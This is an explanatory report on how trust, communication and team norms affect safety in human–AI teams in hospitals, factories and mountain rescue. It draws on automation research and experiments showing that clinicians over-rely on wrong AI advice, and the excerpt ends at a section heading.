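# Human–AI Teams in Factories, Hospitals and Rescue: How Trust, Communication and Norms Affect Safety

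## What counts as a human–AI team, and what trust, norms and communication mean

A human–AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. Hospitals, factories and rescue services now use many such teams. The AI may be software that scores a patient's risk, a robot that lifts parts or a program that searches images. Engineers, psychologists, physicians and organisational researchers all study whether these teams make work safer, but they use the same words for different things. Readers who don't notice this will misread much of the evidence.

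Human–AI teams take different forms in hospitals, factories and rescue work. On a hospital ward, software monitors pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and warns a nurse when a patient seems likely to get worse. The nurse can go to the bedside, call a doctor or carry on with other work. In a factory, a worker fits parts in the same cell as a robot arm that holds the heavy ones. Engineers call such an arm a collaborative robot when it shares a task or workspace with people. In the mountains, a rescue crew flies a drone, and software marks the places in the drone's pictures where a victim might be.

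In a real example of the rescue case, rescuers resumed the search in July 2025 for a climber who had disappeared the previous September on Monviso, in the Alps between Italy and France. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, drones took 2,600 pictures of the north face in five hours, and software analysed them in an afternoon. India TV (2026) reported that the software flagged dozens of anomalies, some of which needed human expertise to assess. One was a red object, so the crew sent a drone back to inspect it. They recognised it as the climber's helmet and found his body.

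### Why the label misleads

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, written by a committee that advised the US military, starts from a 1995 psychological definition of a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Under this definition, a soldier who relies on a helmet or a map is not in a team with it, because it does not depend on the soldier in return. Several people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

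Later definitions add more conditions. One, which *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) takes from an earlier review, includes complementary abilities, roles that adapt during the work, mutual communication, shared awareness of the situation and trust. This definition is hard to apply because it is unclear, for example, what it means for a deterioration warning to "share" the nurse's goal, or how anyone would measure that.

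Researchers apply the label "human–AI team" to very different arrangements. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full, chosen from a map of 419 records. Judging by titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 looked like core studies, with direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After reading the full papers, they removed 36 of the 74 from the core. Of those 36, 16 helped to explain a mechanism but reported no concrete arrangement that could support the claim, 12 were background or theory, and 8 described the arrangement too poorly to classify. The researchers also moved four papers that had looked marginal into the core.

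The mismatch matters most when a claim concerns teamwork among people. Of the 27 papers in the audit that studied one person with one AI, 14 used words such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes. One audited study had endoscopists review videos of lesions with and without AI support. Another put physicians and nurses into simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Only the intensive care study can show how clinicians coordinate with each other when working with an AI. A review that pools the two under "human–AI teams" would mix a finding about AI advice with one about clinical teamwork.

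Shi and colleagues also found that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters because visibility can change how people use the output, even if the software is identical. On a hospital ward, a warning that appears only on a nurse's phone is private advice. If it appears on a screen at the nurses' station, colleagues can discuss it, and if it appears in a log that a manager reads, the manager can use it to check up on the nurse.

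The researchers chose the papers for the audit to expose differences, so the counts describe those 86 papers and not the field as a whole. Classifying the papers also took judgement. Before the final ruling, one pair of coders agreed on the type of arrangement in only nine of the 16 papers they could compare. That weakens confidence in any exact count, but it gives little reason to sort studies by their titles instead.

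Hughes and Habli approached the same problem from the psychology of teams. They classified 54 studies from 53 experimental papers by how the members' tasks depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how communication flows. Five types covered 42 of the studies. The other 12 had combinations of these features that occurred only once or twice.

| Type | Members | How the work fits together | Who leads | Example | Studies |
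|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | In turn: the AI recommends, the person decides | One member | Labelling images | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All interact, in different roles | Shared | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator on a simulated flight | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth, because each needs the other | One member | A person and an AI-controlled drone looking for hostages in a simulation | 6 |
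| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in the same role | Shared | Scoring goals in a video game | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All interact, in the same role | Shared | Agreeing on quiz answers | 3 |

The nurse's warning fits the "AI assistant" type fairly well. The robot cell is closer to forced dependency, at least where the worker cannot hold the part and the arm cannot fit it. The rescue crew is harder to classify because the software could count as a member of a larger group or as an assistant to whoever reviews the pictures. A lesson about sharing leadership in a video game is therefore unlikely to apply to a ward where one nurse makes the decision.

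The sample also only partly matches the workplaces this report covers. Games were the most common application, with ten papers, while five papers covered disaster response. The search included only papers up to April 2025 with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it missed work that used other terms, such as "human–autonomy teams". Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict reading of the definition would exclude 25 of the sampled studies (46%), either because the AI looks like a simple tool or because the person and the AI have the same role.

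### Teammate or tool?

Whether to call an AI system a teammate is a separate and partly practical dispute. The National Academies committee favours the team metaphor. It argues that interdependent work needs coordination, and that this need increases as the technology becomes more capable. Thinking of a team also draws designers' attention to matters they might otherwise neglect, such as how members back each other up and adapt when demands change. Team members need not all be human or work as humans do. The response to the 2021 collapse of the Surfside apartment building in Florida combined people, search dogs and drones, and the dogs did not have to search by the cues a person would use.

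The committee rejects the idea that being on a team implies equal authority or responsibility. It expects a human–AI team to outperform its members working alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its output and control it in time.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, opposes the teammate metaphor. The committee quotes his worry that users who expect a perfect teammate will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed", and lists names he prefers, including "supertools" and "active appliances". Shneiderman (2021) also rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility. In 2007, according to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), Groom and Nass objected that machines lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. Their argument weakens as systems improve, but the argument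 from responsibility does not depend on capability in the same way. As a speaker in Fortune (2026) says of AI, "It can't be hired or fired", so some person has to answer for the process.

Calling an AI an "employee" rather than a "tool" changed how some managers reviewed its work in an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, who registered the design and analysis in advance. According to Success, they gave 1,261 managers, directors and executives five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. Some managers were told that an AI tool had produced the work, and others that it came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex, according to HRD. For most managers the label made little difference. But roughly 23% worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, managers who saw the "AI employee"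 label caught 16% fewer errors than those who saw the "AI tool" label, asked for further review 44% more often, and saw the AI as more accountable and themselves as less so.

This is the most direct evidence for the critics, but it comes from a subgroup working with office documents, not from a hospital ward or a robot cell. It also concerns the word "employee", which implies more than "teammate" does. Interviews in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) point in a similar direction. Designers and developers described delaying or avoiding capable systems when they could not establish who was accountable. The same people found the teammate framing productive for brainstorming, where the output was provisional.

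Several authors look for a word in between. An article in Communications of the ACM defends "co-pilot" because the pilot assigns the co-pilot's duties and keeps ultimate responsibility. Bruni et al., who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick". Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares autonomous systems to working dogs and their users to handlers, who remain answerable for what the dogs do. According to *Instrumental Robots*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm instead argues that a supervised machine and its supervisor act together, so theories of responsibility for joint action should settle who is to blame.

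The committee and Shneiderman both want people in charge, but they disagree about whether the word "team" helps designers more than it misleads users. The answer may depend on the workplace. The definition of a human–AI team strictly requires that the tasks depend on each other, but not that the AI have a conscience, a rank or a share of the blame.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's attitude that a system or colleague will help in a situation of risk and uncertainty. The risk is essential, so a worker whose hands are next to a robot arm needs to trust it much more than a worker behind a locked fence does.

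Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that everyday words for trust fall into two broad groups. These are performance trust, which concerns whether someone or something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. The two can conflict, as in Wood's example of a weapon that reliably hits its targets but takes no account of nearby civilians. A milder conflict could arise in the factory, where a robot arm that stops whenever a hand comes near may finish fewer parts than one that doesn't. A production manager and a fitter could reasonably disagree about which arm deserves more trust.

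Reliance is whether a person actually follows the system, checks it or ignores it. It may not match the person's trust in the system. A nurse may doubt the warnings and still act on each one because the hospital requires it, or believe them and fail to act because two other patients need attention. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure reliance.

Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do in the case at hand. Suppose three in every ten warnings on the ward precede a real decline. A nurse who treats every warning as certain trusts the software too much, and one who dismisses them all trusts it too little. If the software does well with infections but badly with patients just out of surgery, good calibration means trusting it more for infections rather than relying on its average accuracy for both groups.

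Overreliance, which much of the literature calls automation bias, means following an automated system when it is wrong, while underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. Researchers can apply these terms because they know the correct answer. A nurse at the bedside usually does not, so a sensible decision to check the patient first can look like underreliance afterwards. Long reliance on automation can also lead to deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do the task unaided.

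Researchers call it complementarity when a human–AI team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If a nurse alone recognises 70% of deteriorating patients, the software alone 80% and the two together 78%, the software has helped the nurse, but the team has not achieved complementarity because it does worse than the software alone.

Studies that report "trust" should also specify who or what is being trusted. Shi and colleagues distinguish trust in the AI, trust between human teammates, trust in the mixed team and trust in the organisation that uses the system. The drone crew might trust the software but not the colleague who reviews its output. A factory worker might think the robot arm is safe but suspect that the employer will use its recordings to set a faster pace. Fortune reports that in the experiment with AI employees, the label lowered managers' trust in how AI would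 be deployed at work by 10%. That is closer to trust in an employer than to trust in a machine, so better software would not necessarily restore it.

### Norms and formal rules

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about what members do or ought to do, backed by approval or blame. Descriptive norms concern what people commonly do, while injunctive norms concern what they approve or disapprove of. Formal rules differ from social norms because an employer, regulator or professional body writes them down and can enforce them whether or not the group agrees.

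All of these can apply to a single alert, and they may conflict. Suppose hospital policy requires a nurse to assess the patient within 15 minutes of every alert. On a busy night, most nurses glance at the chart and dismiss the alert, and a new colleague soon learns to do the same. The senior nurses may privately disapprove of this, or they may disapprove more strongly of anyone who wakes a doctor over a false alarm. Researchers who examined only the policy would conclude that the ward checks every alert. If they looked only at dismissals, they might blame the nurses' low trust in the software when the cause was pressure from colleagues.

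For this reason, some researchers take a sociotechnical approach, which treats people, technology, tasks and organisation as one system. Introducing an AI system can change norms as well as tasks. For instance, once a log records every dismissed warning, people who dismiss one face a new risk of being blamed.

### Communication and shared knowledge

In closed-loop communication, the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats it back and the sender confirms it. For example, a drone operator radios the coordinates of a possible victim to the party on the ground, the party reads them back, and the operator confirms that they are correct. This helps them catch a misheard digit before the party goes to the wrong place. Many software alerts have no such loop, so a user can click "acknowledge" without understanding which patient is in danger.

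Speaking up means voicing a doubt or objection to someone who can act on it. For example, a fitter speaks up by telling the supervisor that a robot arm swings closer after a software update. Complaining only to a friend who has no control over the arm does not count. The objection can also be about how a person uses the AI, as when a nurse tells a doctor that a low risk score does not fit how the patient looks.

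A team has a shared mental model when its members understand the task, their roles and each other's abilities in the same way. This lets them anticipate what others will need, which is why the National Academies committee treats it as central to coordination. In the robot cell, the fitter and the maintenance technician should both know whether the arm stops before contact or only after it. If the fitter expects the arm to stop before contact but the technician has set it to stop after, the fitter may get hurt even though each may have acted sensibly.

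Transactive memory is a team's knowledge of which member, human or AI, has what information. Members who know where to find information don't all need to hold it themselves. A drone crew has good transactive memory if everyone knows that the software picks out unusual colours on open rock, one volunteer knows the climbing routes and another has the phone records. On Monviso, rescuers used clues from the climber's phone to direct the search to the north face before any software examined a picture.

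### Safety outcomes and proxies

A safety outcome is an event that harms someone or nearly does, such as an injury, a death, a missed diagnosis, a missed victim or a near miss. A proxy is something easier to measure that researchers hope will track the outcome, such as decision accuracy, self-reported workload or a trust rating. In the nurse's case, preventing a death requires the software to detect the decline, the nurse to see the warning and assess the patient, a doctor to order a treatment, and the treatment to work. If a later step fails, the software can become more accurate without preventing any deaths.

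Researchers have good reason to use proxies, because serious harm is rare. If 2% of workers are injured each year and a new system halves that rate, a trial would need roughly 2,300 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. An experiment on decision accuracy can use far fewer people because each participant makes many decisions.

As a result, few studies measure outcomes. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) searched for empirical studies published between January 2011 and April 2023 that involved the intended users of an AI system. Of 481 articles, 13 met their criteria. These studies most often used subjective measures, such as users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. More studies have appeared since, but trust ratings are still hard to interpret because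 they can rise either when the system improves or when people stop noticing its mistakes.

Proxy measures can also mislead in the field. The Monviso search was impressively fast, but the climber had been missing for about ten months, so no search that July could have saved him. The rescuers' safety may have been the more relevant outcome. The drones covered ground too dangerous to search on foot, and comparing injuries among search parties with and without drones would show whether this made rescuers safer.

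## How trust, communication and norms could change safety: the theory

Most of the theory behind human–AI teams comes from research on older automation, such as autopilots and the controllers that run chemical plants. Those systems mostly followed rules written by engineers, whereas current AI systems learn from data, can adapt to their users and may respond differently to the same request. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that these differences add to the older research without invalidating it. For example, if a neural network controls a building's heating, the occupants may lose track of when and why the heater comes on. People had that problem with simpler controllers too, but a network is harder to understand. Schrills and Franke expect AI to intensify other familiar risks in the same way, including people trusting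 a system too much or too little and losing their own skills. Their argument relies on similarities between AI and older automation, so researchers still need to test the old theories on current systems.

### Use, misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field much of its vocabulary. They define "use" as voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the system poorly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is underreliance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

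Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers automate a task, or managers introduce the automation, without enough thought about how it will affect people's performance. People are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A hospital that installs a warning system but gives nurses no time to answer the warnings would be abusing automation, and the nurses might start ignoring the warnings.

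False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers neglect the base rate, meaning how common the problem is. Suppose software warns about 90% of patients who deteriorate and 10% of those who don't. On a ward where 50 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, about one warning in three is correct. On a ward where only 5 in 1,000 do, about one in 23 is correct. Nurses on the second ward have much more reason to ignore the warnings, even though the software distinguishes between the two kinds of patient equally well on both wards.

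### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people's beliefs about a system affect how much they trust it, and that trust affects what they intend to do with it. Lack of time, for example, can still keep them from acting on that intention.

People can base their trust on a system's performance, process or purpose. For the drone crew, performance is how often the image software has found something useful. Process is how the software works, for instance by picking out unusual colours. Purpose is what its designers built it to do, such as searching open rock in daylight. A crew using the software for the first time knows nothing about its performance but may have read about its purpose. In experiments by Muir and Moray that Lee and See describe, operators who had read about the automation's purpose began with a kind of faith in it, and only later judged it by how dependable and predictable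 it was.

Lee and See adapted these categories from research on trust between people, where trust rests on ability, integrity and benevolence. They held that automation has no intentions of its own, so they replaced benevolence with the intentions of its designers. A fitter's trust in a robot arm may therefore depend partly on what the fitter thinks of the people who designed it.

They also describe ways in which trust can fail to match a system's abilities even if it seems right on average. Trust has poor resolution when a large change in ability produces only a small change in trust. It has poor specificity when a person trusts or distrusts the whole system instead of particular functions, or doesn't adjust their trust as conditions change. People's trust can be quite specific. In one set of experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers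 that worked independently.

Reliance also depends on self-confidence. After a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and used it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one. Trust also depends on the kind of error. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because they could learn to correct for the constant fault.

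### The ironies of automation

Calibrated trust is of little use if the person can no longer do the task when the machine fails. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considers what happens to operators when a plant's normal running is automated but they are still expected to take over in an emergency. Designers may automate because they see people as unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate.

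Taking over from a computer requires skills that operators lose without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting in a few steps, but after years of watching a screen may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal just when less is available. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

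Monitoring is difficult for other reasons. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but somebody has to notice if it stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and better than people, no operator can check each decision in time, which is why Bainbridge says the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

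She suggested that operators regularly take hands-on control or practice on a simulator. Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Bainbridge argues from earlier studies, mostly of process plants, and did not measure accidents. Her argument applies best to work in which a person must take over quickly. A radiologist who reads every scan with AI advice still gets practice at reading scans, though perhaps less independently. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her argument and treats variability as an indispensable asset on which most common human factors solutions depend.

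### Machines that people can observe, predict and direct

Bainbridge's operators struggled partly because they could not follow what the computer was doing. *How to make automated systems team players* concludes that designers should build in observability and directability from the start. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) add predictability in *Coactive Design*.

A robot arm is observable if the fitter can see its status, for example from a light that shows when it is about to move. It is predictable if it moves regularly enough for the fitter to plan around it. It is directable if the fitter can influence what it does, say by slowing it down or sending it back. Johnson and colleagues want these properties to work in both directions, so the arm also needs to detect where the fitter's hands are, and a warning from the arm counts as directing the fitter.

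These properties support two kinds of dependence. In "hard" dependence, one member cannot do the job without the other, as when a part is too heavy for the fitter to hold. "Soft" dependence covers optional help, such as telling someone to watch their step. Johnson and colleagues observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependence. A lot of safety communication is optional help of this kind. The part still gets fitted if nobody mentions the oil on the floor, so a team in a hurry may easily skip such remarks.

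Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they aim for enough to support the work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adds that explanations should come with directability, the ability to direct what the system does. Suppose a screen explains that a patient's risk score is low because the pulse is normal, but the nurse knows that the patient takes a drug that keeps the pulse slow. The nurse can spot the error from the explanation, but if there is no way to enter the drug, the score stays wrong for the next person who reads it.

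The case for these properties rests mainly on reasoning about joint work and on experience with robots. In a field study that Johnson and colleagues cite, scientists working with a robot in a desert could not watch it carry out their commands and struggled to understand why it made certain decisions. The study supports the link between these properties and coordination, but it does not show that they reduce injuries.

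### From inputs to outcomes

Researchers who study human teams often arrange such steps in an input–process–outcome model, which the psychologist Joseph McGrath proposed in 1964. Inputs include the members' skills, the design of the task and the organisation around the team. Processes are what members do together to do the work, such as sharing information. Outcomes are results that somebody values, such as the quality of the work or the members' satisfaction.

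*Team Effectiveness 1997-2007* (Mathieu, Maynard and colleagues, 2008) describes how later researchers revised the model. They distinguished processes, which are things a team does, from emergent states, which are conditions a team has that also connect inputs to outcomes. Psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished, is an emergent state, and trust fits this description too. The original model ran in one direction, so later versions feed outcomes back into the team. If a rescue crew ignores a picture the software marked and later learns that the victim was in it, the crew may check every mark the next day, whereas replacing the software or the crew would take longer.

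*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) applies this thinking to AI. Established models explain trust by the characteristics of the user, the technology and the environment. CHAI-T keeps these factors and adds team processes and phases of work, to account for how trust can change as a team gains experience. Hazard-analysis methods such as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) also analyse how the parts of a system affect each other.

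An input–process–outcome model predicts little by itself, but it helps show what a study has left out. A hospital study that records the software's accuracy and the number of deaths, but not what nurses did with the warnings, cannot explain why deaths did or did not fall.

### A worked example: 1,000 patients

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much those missing steps could matter. Of 1,000 patients, 50 deteriorate. The nurse alone notices 80% of them, and the AI alone notices 90%. Each also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 950 patients. The calculation assumes for now that their errors are independent, so the nurse is no more likely to miss a patient the AI missed than one it noticed.

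If the ward acts when either of them warns, it misses a patient only when both fail to warn. This happens to 20% of 10% of the 50 patients, which is one person, but the ward also gets about 180 false alarms. If the ward acts only when both warn, it gets only about 10 false alarms, but it catches 72% of the 50 patients, or 36, and misses 14.

| When the ward acts | Patients missed | False alarms |
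|---|---|---|
| Either the nurse or the AI warns | 1 | about 180 |
| The AI warns | 5 | 95 |
| The nurse is concerned | 10 | 95 |
| Both warn | 14 | about 10 |

The nurse and the AI are equally good in every row, so the large differences come entirely from the decision rule. In practice, this rule is a team norm, which may differ from the hospital's written policy. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) similarly describes effective teams as developing shared structures that guide reliance.

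Teams can also fall between the rows. Suppose the ward follows up every AI warning, but the nurse drops her own concern in a share *d* of the cases that the AI calls low risk. The AI misses five patients. The nurse fails to notice one of them anyway, and now also gives up on a share *d* of the other four:

patients missed = 5 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*)

false alarms = 95 + 85.5 × (1 − *d*)

Here *d* measures how much the nurse relies on the AI's reassurance. As *d* rises from 0 to 1, missed patients rise from one to five and false alarms fall from about 180 to 95. When *d* is 1, the ward does exactly as well as the AI alone, because the nurse still examines patients but her judgement no longer changes what happens.

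A high *d* can be reasonable. Raising *d* from 0 to 1 avoids about 21 false alarms for every extra patient missed. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, that saves about three and a half hours of work per missed patient. Many hospitals would gladly spend that time to avoid missing a patient, but a ward with one nurse may not have it. The National Academies' report also accepts that relying on a less accurate AI can make sense if it frees people for something more important.

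The example also assumes that staff take every alarm equally seriously. Under the "either" rule they would have to respond to about 230 alarms, only 49 of them real. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. Otherwise people begin to ignore the alarm. Missing only one patient is therefore a best case. Researchers can still use such calculations as a benchmark. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley compared people using automated aids with several models of how they could have combined their own judgement with the aid's.

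#### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption. The nurse and the AI may both look at the same pulse and blood tests, and a nurse who sees a low score first may not look as hard. Let *c* be the share of the AI's missed patients whom the nurse would also fail to notice. Independence makes *c* equal to 0.2, and the formula becomes:

patients missed = 5 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *d*)

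If *c* is 0.6, the "either" rule misses three patients instead of one, even if the nurse never drops a concern. If *c* is 1, the ward misses five whatever the nurse does, because she also misses every patient the AI misses. As *c* rises to 1, the "both" rule improves from 14 missed patients to 10, because the nurse and the AI catch more of the same patients. False alarms also change if they overlap. At the extreme, if the nurse and the AI raise false alarms for the same 95 patients, each rule produces 95.

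The National Academies' report similarly argues that calibrating a person's trust in a machine does not matter when the two tend to do well and badly on the same cases. A hospital that wants a second opinion therefore needs a nurse who has different information from the AI, for instance because she has talked to the patient.

If Bainbridge is right, the nurse's 80% may not last either. Suppose that after years with the AI she notices only 60% of deteriorating patients. With independent errors, the "either" rule now misses two patients instead of one, a difference few wards would detect. If she always defers to the AI, the number of missed patients doesn't change. The ward would probably not notice her loss of skill until a day when the AI fails, when she would miss 20 patients in every 50 instead of 10.

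### Predictions that evidence could refute

A theory that fits any result is no help to a hospital, so it matters what the arguments above rule out.

In theory, how well a nurse's trust matches the AI's reliability should matter more than how much she trusts it overall. Suppose half of the patients have infections and half are recovering from surgery, with 25 in each group deteriorating. The AI misses one infected patient and four surgical patients, and its overall accuracy is still 90%. The nurse is equally good with both groups and drops about half of her concerns. If she chooses which ones to drop at random, the ward misses three deteriorating patients on average. If she trusts the AI about infections but keeps her concerns about surgical patients, the average falls to 1.8. If she does the opposite, it rises to 4.2. There are about 138 false alarms in all three cases. A questionnaire about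 her general trust in the AI could also give the same score each time.

This prediction would fail if teams with higher average trust did better regardless of when they trusted the AI, or if teaching people when the AI errs changed how they relied on it but not how well they performed. The National Academies' report cites conflicting findings on whether calibrating trust is enough to improve performance. Some of these findings may come from tasks where the person and the machine made the same errors, but researchers need to measure that overlap before using it to explain the conflict.

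In theory, a team should detect fewer cases when its members withhold doubts. If a nurse's errors are independent of the AI's, and she keeps quiet about one more in every ten of her concerns when the AI rates the risk as low, the ward detects 0.4 fewer cases per 1,000 patients. Speaking up should restore those detections but also add some false alarms. If people voice more doubts and colleagues act on them, but the team detects no more cases, the added doubts contained no useful information.

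Researchers cannot tell from final results whether people had doubts. A ward with *c* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.5 misses three patients, and so does a ward with *c* at 0.6 and *d* at 0. On the first ward the nurse noticed something but didn't speak up, so encouraging her to do so would help. On the second she noticed nothing about the missed patients, so she needs better information. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to record what people think before they see the AI's output. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, report that clinical teams outperform both people and AI alone when the clinicians have learned to question the AI and it gives evidence for its advice. That fits the prediction, although it doesn't separate the effect of questioning from that of better evidence.

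Norms about blame should change how much staff rely on the AI, even if neither they nor the AI become more accurate. When the nurse is concerned but the AI rates the patient low risk, only about one patient in 22 is deteriorating. A nurse who cared only about avoiding blame would call the doctor if she expected at least 21 times as much blame for missing a deteriorating patient as for raising a false alarm. If her colleagues accept "the computer said low risk" as an excuse, she will expect less blame for a missed patient and drop more of her concerns. If managers punish staff for dismissing the AI's warnings, she will follow more of them.

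An experiment could test this by telling some participants that they will answer for errors after following the AI, and others that they will answer for errors after overruling it. If both groups relied on the same AI equally, the prediction would be wrong, at least for that kind of blame. An experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which Lee and See describe, offers indirect support. Participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person but was actually the same controller. Trust predicted the decision more strongly when they believed the controller was automatic. When they believed it was a person, they were more likely to hand over control if they thought they themselves seemed untrustworthy. The researchers suggested that people feel solely responsible when they work with a machine but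 share responsibility with a colleague. They did not vary blame directly, so other explanations remain possible.

### Does trust cause reliance or follow it?

The main objection to this theory is that trust may explain much less than it seems to. According to the National Academies' report, many studies define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. Such studies cannot show that trust causes reliance, because they do not measure the two separately. Questionnaires avoid this problem but raise others. For example, there is some evidence that distrust is a separate attitude, not just a low level of trust. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of the research, found that trust was the most studied outcome of human–AI teaming, in 11 publications, but studying trust as an outcome does not show how it affects safety.

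Reliance may also lead to trust. People who use a system see it work and come to trust it, while people who avoid it have little chance to change their minds. Lee and See include this loop in their theory. The effect is strongest for automation that acts, such as a pump controller, because people can only watch it work by letting it run, whereas they can observe a warning system without obeying it. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust may therefore end up with one always using the controller and the other never using it. A survey at that point would find a strong link between trust and reliance, but it could not show which came first.

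Lee and See reply that trust and reliance influence each other, so researchers need to follow them over time. In one analysis, an equation in which trust changed gradually after faults accounted for 60–86% of the variation in operators' patterns of reliance. That is a good fit, but a third factor, such as workload, could still affect both trust and reliance.

Better evidence comes from changing what people believe without changing the machine. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowdown. The gossip could not have made the warnings more accurate, so what people heard must have affected their behaviour. It is less clear that trust, rather than a simple estimate of the error rate, was responsible.

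Despite this uncertainty, researchers can test the safety predictions about speaking up and blame without measuring trust, because these predictions concern what people do. Testing the prediction about calibration requires measuring trust separately for different kinds of case, before people rely on the system, so a single questionnaire at the end of a study would not be enough.

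## Experiments with professionals who receive AI advice

Researchers can measure how AI advice changes a professional's decisions by asking for judgements on the same cases without advice, with correct advice and with incorrect advice. They know the right answers, so they can count how often advice prevents a mistake and how often it causes one. If they also assign people to these conditions at random, they can rule out that one group had easier cases or better nurses.

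Many experiments include only part of this comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. These figures show that readers followed the suggestions, but researchers also need the same readers' accuracy without suggestions to measure how much the wrong ones hurt.

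The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Two groups worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. For one group, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Because neither group worked without AI, the trial shows how the errors affected these physicians' performance, but not whether they would do better without AI.

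### Nurses and a misleading risk score

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that did include a condition without AI. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants performed well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low.

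The participants used an early warning tool in four configurations. The first provided no AI assistance. The second showed the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. The third showed the patient's vital signs with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, and the fourth combined the annotations with the percentage.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages compare performance scores, not the share of patients that nurses judged correctly, which could not fall by more than 100%.

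The AI struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so the nurses could have complemented it by catching its errors. But when they saw misleading predictions for these cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. They could recognise the patients the AI missed, but gave up their own judgement once they saw its score, which corresponds to a low *c* and a high *d* in the ward example with 1,000 patients.

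Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect on performance. In follow-up analyses, Morey and colleagues found signs that nurses could not reliably tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They conclude that the AI changed how nurses thought about the patients, and that the nurses were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because a rating of concern is weak evidence of how someone arrived at it.

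Nearly all the participants were students, and they reviewed records, whereas a nurse on a ward can also go and look at the patient. More experienced staff might resist bad advice better, as the most experienced radiologists did in Dratsch's study, though even they did much worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. But Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

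### Why average scores can mislead

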